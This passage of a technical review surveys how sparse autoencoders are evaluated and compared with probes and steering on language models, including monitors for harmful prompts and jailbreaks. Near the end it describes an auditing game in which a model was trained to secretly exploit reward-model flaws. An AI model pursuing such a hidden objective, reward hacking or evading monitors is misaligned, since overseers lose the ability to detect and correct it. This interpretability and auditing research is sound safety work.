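| Known concepts with a latent | Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million latents | About 60% of London boroughs | The boroughs Sonnet can list |

None of these figures is a percentage of the model, and the Sonnet and GPT-4 rows do not show which dictionary is better.

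### Variance explained

Variance explained is one minus the normalised reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues reported that it was at least 65%, so the reconstructions may miss up to 35% of the variance. Variance is a squared quantity, so when 35% is missing, the error vector is typically 59% as long as the activation vector, measured from the mean.

A much higher percentage can still hide large errors if the activations vary mostly along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates the error along that direction from the error in all the others:

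$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $w$ is the main direction's share of the variance, and each $E$ is a normalised error. In the middle of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 99.9% because of a few extremely large values, often at the first token, that depend little on the text. SAEs reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly and explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, which carry most of the information about the text.

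OpenAI reduced this problem by scaling every activation to the same length. Anthropic instead multiplied all activations by one constant, which does not reduce it. If half of Sonnet's variance lay along one direction that the SAE reconstructed perfectly, capturing 65% of the total variance would mean capturing only 30% of the rest. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

### Why 98.2% and 10% describe the same result

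Reconstruction errors matter most if they change what the model does. Gao and colleagues therefore measured GPT-4's downstream loss with their largest SAE. They expressed the result in two ways. The usual one is the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activations at that layer, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when those activations are all set to zero. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%.

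This measure is lenient because zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers have computed, so almost any copy does far better. If GPT-4's normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 11.5, the loss from guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.17. With a milder baseline that raised the loss only to 3, the same 2.17 would score 83%.

The baseline also makes it hard to compare SAEs at different sites. In 2023, Anthropic's 4,096-latent dictionary recovered only 79%, but its baseline removed one MLP layer and left the rest of the model intact. The higher figure for GPT-4 therefore does not show that its SAE reconstructs activations more accurately.

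Gao and colleagues considered it more natural to measure the loss by how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach it. With the SAE's copy of its activations inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two results are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of compute, for example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a 12% higher loss, or 2.24 instead of 2. An increase of 0.1 or 0.2 can therefore be a tiny fraction of the increase from zeroing and still be equivalent to losing most of the compute used to train GPT-4.

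Compute-equivalent loss gives a better sense of how much performance GPT-4 loses with the copy inserted, but it is still an average, so it does not show which abilities get worse. GPT-4 with the copy inserted may also behave quite differently from a smaller model with the same loss. Two models can give the correct token the same probability but assign different probabilities to all the others. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured *KL divergence*, which compares the full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement.

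The 10% figure is also for a single layer. Explaining the whole model with SAEs would require replacing the activations at many layers, and the errors would probably add up.

### Looking for concepts the model knows

None of these measures shows which concepts are missing. For their feature survey, Templeton and colleagues chose families of concepts that Sonnet knows and looked for a latent for each one, in three steps:

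1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. A person judged whether any explanation named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

An explanation such as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count. One that said "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

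Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest, with 34 million latents, had gaps. Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. The SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, the team studied chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. It chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

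The share of concepts with a latent therefore depends on how common the concepts are. In each dictionary, the share passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Applied to the live counts, that rule gives these approximate thresholds:

| Latents trained | Live latents | Frequency at which half the concepts have a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.03 million | Just under once per million tokens |
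| 4 million | 2.7 million | Just under once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 11.7 million | Just under once per 12 million tokens |

When the team divided out the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. This is the paper's most useful result for planning a larger dictionary. It implies that a lab needs on the order of a billion live latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

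The number of latents to train could be much higher than that. In Anthropic's three runs, the number of live latents grew roughly as the 0.7 power of dictionary size. If that trend continued, a billion live latents would require training about 19 billion. A recipe that leaves fewer latents dead, such as OpenAI's, would require training far fewer.

The SAE's training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the study can't show whether a rare concept lacks a latent because the SAE saw too few examples or because Sonnet itself represents it weakly. The test can also miss a latent that ranks below fifth on the last token or has a poor explanation. It covers only concepts that someone thought to look for, most of them with simple names. The thresholds may not apply to a concept like a model's plan to mislead a user, which has no single word to count.

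An SAE's copy may contain information about something even if no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. The copy might then be good enough for the model to answer questions about the city, even though a person searching for a New York City latent would not find one.

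Gao and colleagues ran a broader test on known concepts, using 61 yes/no classification tasks that covered properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result. For GPT-4, these scores improved during SAE training, even though the training did not use the labels. The scores were also better than those from single coordinates of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model naturally represents.

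### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE's errors would matter less if they were random noise with no effect on the model's predictions. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing activations with the SAE's copies and, separately, with random points equally far from the originals. The copies changed the model's predictions several times as much as the random points did, which suggested that SAEs lose something the model particularly depends on.

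Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but found that the choice of random directions explained much of it. Gurnee had moved activations in completely random directions, including many along which real activations hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two others. At layer 6, these changes affected predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same size, but the match was less consistent at other layers.

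SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful for their size. But if they disrupt the model about as much as adding part of the difference between two real activations, they probably contain information the model uses.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They fitted a linear map on about 150,000 tokens to predict each error from the original activation, then tested it on another 97,000. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE.

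Missing latents would produce predictable errors. Suppose the toy dictionary from the start of the report has latents for French and sport but none for legal language. For the activation (3, −2, 2), its copy is (3, −2, 0) and its error is (0, 0, 2). A linear map can predict that error from the third number of the activation. A larger dictionary with a legal-language latent could remove it.

The part of the error that the linear map can't predict, which Engels and colleagues called nonlinear error, is more of a problem for scaling. At the middle layer of each Gemma model, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents fixed, so nearly all the improvement came from reducing the linear part. At the other layers they examined, nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, though they had fewer SAEs to compare.

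They also tested whether a poor encoder alone explains the nonlinear error. They kept the dictionary but used a search algorithm instead of the encoder to choose the active latents and their strengths. This lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The linear and nonlinear parts each increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

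The evidence that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features is weaker. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but too small to show that the two parts are fundamentally different.

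### Whether larger dictionaries would remove the error

If nonlinear error stayed constant at every dictionary size, adding latents would never remove it. This would also help explain the floor in OpenAI's scaling law. But Engels and colleagues tested dictionaries of only up to about a million latents, and they described a plateau beyond that size as a hypothesis. They also found that nonlinear error falls when more latents are active per token.

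Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for the cause in the shape of the activations. They fitted a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. They then compared the fits with several geometric measures, including these two:

- *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent ways in which an activation can vary locally. A curved line in a large space has an intrinsic dimension of one, and a curved surface has two.
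- *Curvature* describes how quickly the activations depart from a flat approximation.

In both models, these measures were better than depth alone at predicting how much a layer benefited from a larger dictionary. Because the measures vary together in real models, the team also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in which it could vary them separately. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

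Intrinsic dimension would matter so much because covering a shape with more dimensions takes many more latents. If a shape has $D$ dimensions and the SAE uses one latent at a time, halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes $2^D$ times as many of them. The squared error then falls roughly as $n^{-2/D}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. With $D$ at 1, as for the circle of weekdays, doubling the number of latents cuts the error to a quarter. With $D$ at 10, halving the error takes 32 times as many latents. Real SAEs combine many latents, so these exact rates do not apply, but the difficulty of covering high-dimensional shapes may still explain why some layers benefit so little from larger dictionaries.

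If this argument is right, the error keeps shrinking towards zero as dictionaries grow, so the remaining error may not be a true floor. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about curvature in general. Zaher and colleagues had only two dictionary sizes at most layers, too few to fit a floor. They could fit one at only six layers, where its height followed the pattern they expected.

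Larger dictionaries would therefore probably reduce the error further, but possibly too slowly to remove most of it in practice. Michaud and colleagues warned that some of that reduction might occur without the dictionary capturing any new concepts.

### No ground truth to optimise

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the latents are the right ones. Templeton and colleagues listed this as a limitation in their 2024 paper, under "Inability to Evaluate". They wrote that the "ground truth" objective for SAEs is unclear, so even a precise scaling law for the loss may not track progress on interpretability.

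Later results show that this is a practical problem. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on several tasks, including detecting concepts and separating them from one another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with less error at the same sparsity did not reliably do better on these tasks. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Saraswatula and Klindt in which rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction made reconstruction worse but improved concept detection.

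The problem is clearest with artificial data, where researchers choose the correct directions themselves. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on data in which some features occur only with others, as the word "short" occurs only with an initial S. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents pointed far from any true feature. The median cosine similarity of latents to their closest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, an angle of 60 to 46 degrees. The test required 0.95, or about 18 degrees.

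The SAEs also had about ten times as many active latents as the data had active features. The labs kept their SAEs much sparser relative to dictionary size, and Chanin and colleagues had recovered all the features in a toy setting where the features occurred independently. The experiment therefore shows only that the Sonnet or GPT-4 latents could be wrong despite a low reconstruction error, not that they are wrong.

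Labs can look for problems without knowing the model's true features by comparing several training runs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged while dictionaries from different random seeds agree barely more than chance. A lab that stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off could therefore end up with a dictionary that mostly reflects its random starting point.

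Another response is to change the training objective. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, which is closer to what a user cares about. But the model could produce the same output through different internal computations, so one version is also trained to match the activations in later layers. Lee and Heimersheim found that the latents of end-to-end SAEs did not affect GPT-2 small's output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs. A latent's effect is not a ground truth either, but the result gives no sign that the new objective finds directions that matter more to the model's computation.

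Anthropic has since presented the Sonnet paper more cautiously. The original web page from May 2024 begins with the concern that SAEs might not scale, then says the team is "pleased to report extracting high-quality features". The preprint Anthropic posted in May 2026 adds an abstract that lists the main results, then warns that the set of latents is incomplete and that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

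The original text already acknowledged both problems much further down, so the abstract mainly makes them more prominent. In the body of the 2026 version, the team still says it has seen no evidence of illusions caused by messy feature splitting. By then, Chanin and colleagues had found absorption, a closely related fault, in every SAE they tested, though they had no access to Anthropic's.

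## Testing whether dictionaries beat simpler tools

Researchers can work around the missing ground truth by giving an SAE and a rival method the same task, usually detecting a concept in text or steering a model towards or away from it, and comparing the results. The two 2024 papers on production models contain almost no such comparisons. Gao and colleagues left downstream applications of the GPT-4 latents to future work. Templeton and colleagues ran one small test against directions they built from a handful of examples.

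### The few-shot test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues chose seven cases where a latent had steered the model successfully and had taken only one or two example texts to find. For each case, they built a comparison direction from the same examples by averaging Sonnet's middle-layer activations on the last token of the positive examples and subtracting the average for the negative ones. They then added this direction to the model's activations, adjusting its strength by hand until the output either changed usefully or became nonsense.

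In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the rival direction steered about as well as the latent. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latent was useful. The team also could not interpret any of the few-shot directions from the texts that most strongly activated them.

The choice of cases favoured the latents because the test included only cases where the latent had already succeeded. The latent could therefore win or tie, but not lose.

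A direction built from one or two examples is also a weak opponent for statistical reasons. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and everything else that varies between texts adds random noise of typical length $\sigma$. With $m$ positive and $m$ negative examples, the difference of the averages contains the concept plus noise of length about $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to the concept, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction is about

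$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2\sigma^2/m}}$$

With a hypothetical $\sigma$ of 3, the estimate improves quickly as examples are added:

| Examples of each kind | Cosine similarity | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 77° |
| 10 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 100 | 0.92 | 23° |

With one example of each kind, most of the direction is noise, which would explain why nobody could interpret it.

The latent does not have this problem because the SAE learned its direction earlier, from far more text, so the examples are needed only to identify it. Typically, only a few hundred of the 34 million latents are active on a single prompt. A researcher can then read what the most active ones respond to, which is information the subtraction does not use.

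Templeton and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that people usually have more than a few examples, in which case other methods might work as well or better. They had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods, and said they did not yet know whether the few-shot advantage mattered in practice.

### Where an SAE could have an advantage

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is a kind of linear probe, since it reads one direction and fires above a threshold. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) explicitly treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Unlike SAE training, probe training uses labelled examples and picks the direction that best separates them, which could be the latent's own. If those examples are plentiful and resemble the text the probe will later process, a single latent has little chance of doing better.

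An SAE's advantage therefore has to come in other situations, such as when labels are scarce, the text is unfamiliar or nobody thought to label the concept. Anthropic's case for SAEs relied mainly on the shortage of labels and on unexpected concepts. Templeton and colleagues argued that a dictionary only has to be trained once to yield millions of directions, and researchers can then find the right one with a few well-chosen prompts. A conventional probe may need a separate dataset for each concept.

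They also argued that an SAE can reveal concepts nobody would have predicted. For example, they had not expected the latent for internal conflict to be active when Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. They also cited Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for directions that represent whether a square holds a black or a white piece, but the model represented whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. An SAE doesn't require researchers to guess the concept in advance, so it can find directions that a probe for the wrong concept might miss.

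Both arguments are reasonable, but they need evidence that latents work well enough to replace many separate probes, or that people using SAEs find things they would otherwise have missed. Neither argument requires a latent to beat a well-trained probe on a familiar concept.

### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about the Sonnet paper on 5 May 2024, sixteen days before it came out. In his review, he judged that Anthropic had fulfilled three of them, including a proof of concept on a useful type of task. The seven unfulfilled predictions included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least about as well as existing methods could.

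Casper praised the experiments but had two objections to the steering examples. Anthropic had looked for impressive effects among the latents it happened to find, instead of starting with a fixed list of changes and trying to make each one. It had also not compared the results with finetuning, model editing or other ways of changing behaviour. He conceded that a comparison would be difficult because an SAE takes so much compute up front, but thought it was still needed. As a better example, he cited 2024 research by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had used SAE latents to remove a bias from a classifier.

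Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic said these experiments were aimed at establishing that latents have the expected causal effects, "rather than improving steering performance as an end in itself", and the demonstrations suit that aim. But the paper's opening also links scaling to a practical contribution to AI safety, and Casper was right that such a claim needs a baseline.

He also suspected that "safety washing" might explain the research better than practical safety work would. Missing baselines are weak evidence about motives, and within about five months Anthropic had published two studies that included some of those baselines, neither with results especially favorable to SAEs.

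### Detecting harmful prompts

The first study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on raw activations. The task was to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones, using activations from an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE for Sonnet had 1 million latents and was trained on text chosen to over-represent biology.

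A classifier needs one set of numbers per prompt, but a model computes activations for every token. The researchers tried using only the last token's activations and taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Classifiers using the highest latent values did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better, on test prompts written by a language model. On prompts written by people, classifiers using raw activations from the last token did slightly better.

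The clearest gain came on text unlike the training data. The researchers translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encoded others in formats such as base64. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The classifier using latents reached 0.96 and the one using raw activations reached 0.90, which means they ranked about 4% and 10% of such pairs wrongly.

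This supports the hope that latents generalise better to unfamiliar formats. But this SAE had also been trained on extra biology text, so the result is weaker evidence that one general dictionary can serve every purpose. A lab that has to know the topic before training the SAE loses part of the SAE's advantage over a probe. The latents also did not help on the human-written prompts, which are probably closer to what a deployed classifier would receive.

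The latents proved more useful for finding a flaw in the data. One latent that pushed strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. These instructions happened to be more common in the harmless training prompts. Bricken and colleagues wrote three such instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that did not use an SAE, then rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless.

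For comparison, they looked for texts that activated the most heavily weighted coordinates of the raw activations and found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had far less effect. The SAE helped them find a serious weakness in an ordinary probe. However, single coordinates are a poor tool for this purpose, and they did not test whether counting words or reading the prompts that the probe classified as harmless with the most confidence would have revealed the same pattern.

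The researchers also trained a classifier on only the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as the others, so this error also contained information about harmfulness. They suggested that shrinkage might leave a faint trace of each active latent in the error. They concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be the better choice when performance matters most.

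### Larger tests of probing

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes/no classification datasets. They deliberately included conditions that should favour SAEs: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses them should need less data and be less affected by flaws in the data.

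Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes by imitating how a practitioner chooses a method. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. They did this first with only ordinary methods to choose from, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and then with SAE probes added. Counting the datasets on which an SAE probe wins would not have been a good test, because two equally good methods would each win about half the time by chance, and a practitioner has to choose a method before seeing the test results.

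SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results in any of the four conditions. The researchers also tested uses in which SAEs had looked promising, including finding spurious correlations, spotting wrong labels and classifying from a whole passage instead of its last token. In each case, they got similar results with simple methods that did not use SAEs. This weakens the most favourable reading of Anthropic's classifier study, in which latents had helped with such problems.

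Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 on a task close to practical monitoring. The team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on unfamiliar data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on this data.

A single SAE latent could not fit the training data well. Combinations of about 20 latents fit it well and worked on similar test data, but they were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap, which suggests that the lack of chat transcripts in Anthropic's training text may have mattered more for practical use than it had seemed.

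The DeepMind team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. These did worse on unfamiliar prompts too. The SAE had therefore discarded some information relevant to harmful intent, and choosing the wrong latents was not the only problem. This result was one reason DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority.

Anthropic had found that latents generalised better, while DeepMind found that they generalised worse. The studies used different models, SAEs, concepts and kinds of unfamiliar text, so they do not directly contradict each other. An SAE trained on extra biology text may handle a translated biology question well, while a general one may do badly on jailbreaks. DeepMind's test is more relevant to an assessor because people trying to evade a monitor are more likely to use jailbreaks than faithful translations.

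### Steering against bias and refusal

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published on 25 October 2024, was the company's first quantitative test of steering with the Sonnet latents. The researchers chose 29 latents related to social bias and politics from the 34-million-latent SAE. They steered the model with each one at strengths between −20 and 20 and measured its general knowledge, its bias on the BBQ question-answering benchmark, and its choices on questions about abortion and immigration.

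Steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general knowledge for any of the 29 latents, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that range. Some latents worked as hoped within that range. For example, increasing one for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

Other effects were harder to predict from the labels. Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Steering with a latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering with one labelled as about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the texts on which a latent fires are not a reliable guide to the effects of steering with it.

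In limited experiments on the abortion and immigration questions, the team compared steering SAE latents with prompting. Prompting had about as much effect on the intended topic and about as many side effects, so the team did not show that training an SAE gave any advantage over it. They did not compare latents with steering directions built from labelled examples.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. Steering with latents linked to refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

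### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares steering methods on several hundred concepts in Gemma 2. A model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work a given concept into its answer. For example, it might have to mention baseball while giving advice on writing a letter. A language model then grades the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The total is the harmonic mean:

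$$\frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is also 0, so mentioning the concept often cannot make up for writing nonsense. The test is therefore much stricter than the Golden Gate demonstration, where an answer could be memorable even if it wasn't useful.

Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, the results were approximately:

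| Method | What it changes | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions to the model | 0.89 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights, trained on examples | 0.62 |
| Difference of means | Activations, along a direction from labelled examples | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | Activations, along one dictionary direction | 0.17 |

Templeton and colleagues had tested the difference of means with one or two examples. With a proper training set, it beat SAE latents. It detected concepts with an AUC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for latents chosen by their existing labels. Choosing latents with labelled data raised their AUC to about 0.9 but did not improve steering.

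The poor scores could be due to bad labels, or to latents that respond to a concept without causing the model to express it. They were not due to missing concepts, because Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of existing Gemma Scope latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested that possibility in May 2026. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For every latent, they measured how often it fired in a post and turned this into a yes/no prediction. They then compared the predictions with each tag, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is:

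$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference value, which the researchers set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss, so the score strongly favours latents that rarely fire off topic.

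They next filtered out latents with a low "output score", an estimate of how well a latent can steer the model, and kept the 50 best pairs of latents and tags. This filter addresses a problem from Anthropic's bias study, where the texts that activated a latent did not predict its effects. They also chose a separate steering strength for each pair, using cross-validation so that the reported scores did not come from the instructions used to choose it.

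With these changes, SAE steering scored close to LoRA's result in the original benchmark but still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argued that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. They acknowledged that this argument does not help someone choosing a tool for a task that a prompt can do. The argument matters more if the goal is to understand or control a model that might ignore its instructions.

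The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. LoRA was scored on concepts that Wu and colleagues had fixed beforehand, whereas the SAE was scored on the 50 pairs that looked best after a search of the dictionary. A user who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that the dictionary has no good latent for it. The method also needs labelled data, so part of Anthropic's original argument for SAEs no longer applies.

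Still, the result changes what AxBench implies, because some latents can steer well if a researcher selects them for their effects and tunes their strength. Jørgensen and Hansen found usable latents in both sparser and less sparse SAEs, so the low sparsity of the SAEs in the original test probably does not explain its poor results, and bad selection is a more likely cause.

### Whether better scores predict better tools

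SAEBench tests whether labs whose SAEs lose to simple methods could catch up by improving scores on the measures they already use, such as reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of different designs. The measures include reconstruction, automated interpretability, detecting concepts with a few latents, removing knowledge from a model and changing one concept without affecting others.

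One of the tests starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, a classifier meant to predict a person's profession from a biography might be trained on data where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it can score well by using gender alone. Researchers then switch off a few latents related to gender and measure how well the classifier predicts professions in biographies where gender no longer reveals the answer. An SAE does well if those latents contain the information about gender and little else.

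The nested Matryoshka SAEs show most clearly why reconstruction error is a poor guide to such tasks. A lab selecting an SAE by reconstruction error would have rejected them, because they were slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures. But they were much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

The 2024 evidence that TopK and JumpReLU improve reconstruction does not show that their latents make better classifiers or steering directions. SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so the design that scores best on it may still perform worse than a probe.

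### The auditing game

The most favourable practical evidence comes from a task in which participants could not train a probe at the start because they did not know what to look for. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, published the results of an auditing game. They had trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the language model about 52 invented flaws in reward models, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited flaws that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. This suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, even when users would not want the result.

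Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their techniques included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model through an interface and did not find the objective.

SAEs helped here in the way Anthropic had predicted in 2024. An auditor could look at which latents were active during suspicious behaviour, see that they concerned flaws in reward models, and form a hypothesis without having listed that concept beforehand. This is better evidence that SAEs are useful in practice than steering a model with a latent chosen for its entertaining effects.

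However, the game does not isolate how much the SAE contributed, because the team that failed also lacked the weights and training data. The training documents also described the reward model's flaws openly, so a good text search could find them. If a model developed a hidden goal during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to search. To measure the SAE's contribution, researchers would need to compare teams that differed only in whether they had the SAE, and repeat the game with several objectives.

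### How to run a fair comparison

For a fair test, researchers should choose the concepts or behaviours before looking in the dictionary. If a concept has no usable latent, they should count that as a failure for the SAE. In an audit, naming the target would give away the answer, so someone outside the teams should choose the objective and keep it hidden.

Every method should then get the same information. If researchers use 200 labelled texts to choose a latent, the probe should train on the same 200. If a person reads descriptions of the candidate latents, researchers should spend a similar amount of time improving the probe's examples or the prompt. They should also repeat the test with different amounts of data, because the ranking can change. In *Steering Clear*, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) used a toy setup and found that simple steering vectors usually beat more flexible methods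 when data were scarce but lost ground on complex tasks when data were plentiful. Their setup did not include a language model or superposition, so the result supports varying the amount of data but does not show where the ranking would change in practice.

All methods also need comparable tuning. For detection, this includes how to combine information from different tokens, which made a large difference in Anthropic's classifier study. For steering, it includes how strongly to steer. Researchers should choose these settings on validation data and report results on separate data.

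The final test data should differ from the training data in ways that matter for the intended use. For a monitor, this means including human-written prompts, other languages and deliberate attempts to evade it. AUC alone is not enough to evaluate a monitor. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms to find 90 harmful prompts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make the monitor far more usable but might barely change its AUC.

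The total compute a team needs depends on whether it trains the dictionary itself. For Gemma 2 9B, training one SAE with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens takes about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. To train a probe on 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each, running the first half of the model takes about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, and fitting the probe adds very little. Training the SAE therefore takes as much compute as training about 10,000 probes, or about 26,000 if no other SAE shares the activations it trains on.

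A lab with a few hundred known concepts would use far less compute to train probes than to train a dictionary, even if it trained each probe several times. Collecting labels might cost more than the compute, though a language model can now write or label many of the examples. But someone who downloads a finished dictionary from Gemma Scope can try a latent with very little compute, because DeepMind has already done the training.

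The compute needed to run a monitor can differ too. If the monitor uses one known latent, a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary only has to compute that latent, which takes about as much work as a linear probe, while a TopK dictionary has to compute every latent.

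## Deciding whether to continue

By early 2025, all three labs could train large dictionaries, but simpler tools had matched or beaten SAEs in most direct comparisons. In response, Anthropic redesigned its dictionaries to trace how a model computes an answer, and OpenAI used SAEs to investigate why some finetuned models misbehave. Google DeepMind gave up most of its research on improving SAEs but later released a larger collection of them.

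### Anthropic's move to tracing computations

The Sonnet dictionaries covered one layer, and training a separate SAE for every layer would have produced many duplicate latents. Lindsey and colleagues gave a hypothetical example with five layers. Two features are present in all five, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents to describe these three features.

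In October 2024, Anthropic introduced the *crosscoder*, a joint dictionary for many layers that removes these duplicates. Each latent has one strength per token but a separate direction for each layer, so a single latent can represent a feature across layers. Crosscoders also address cross-layer superposition, which the Sonnet SAEs could handle only partly.

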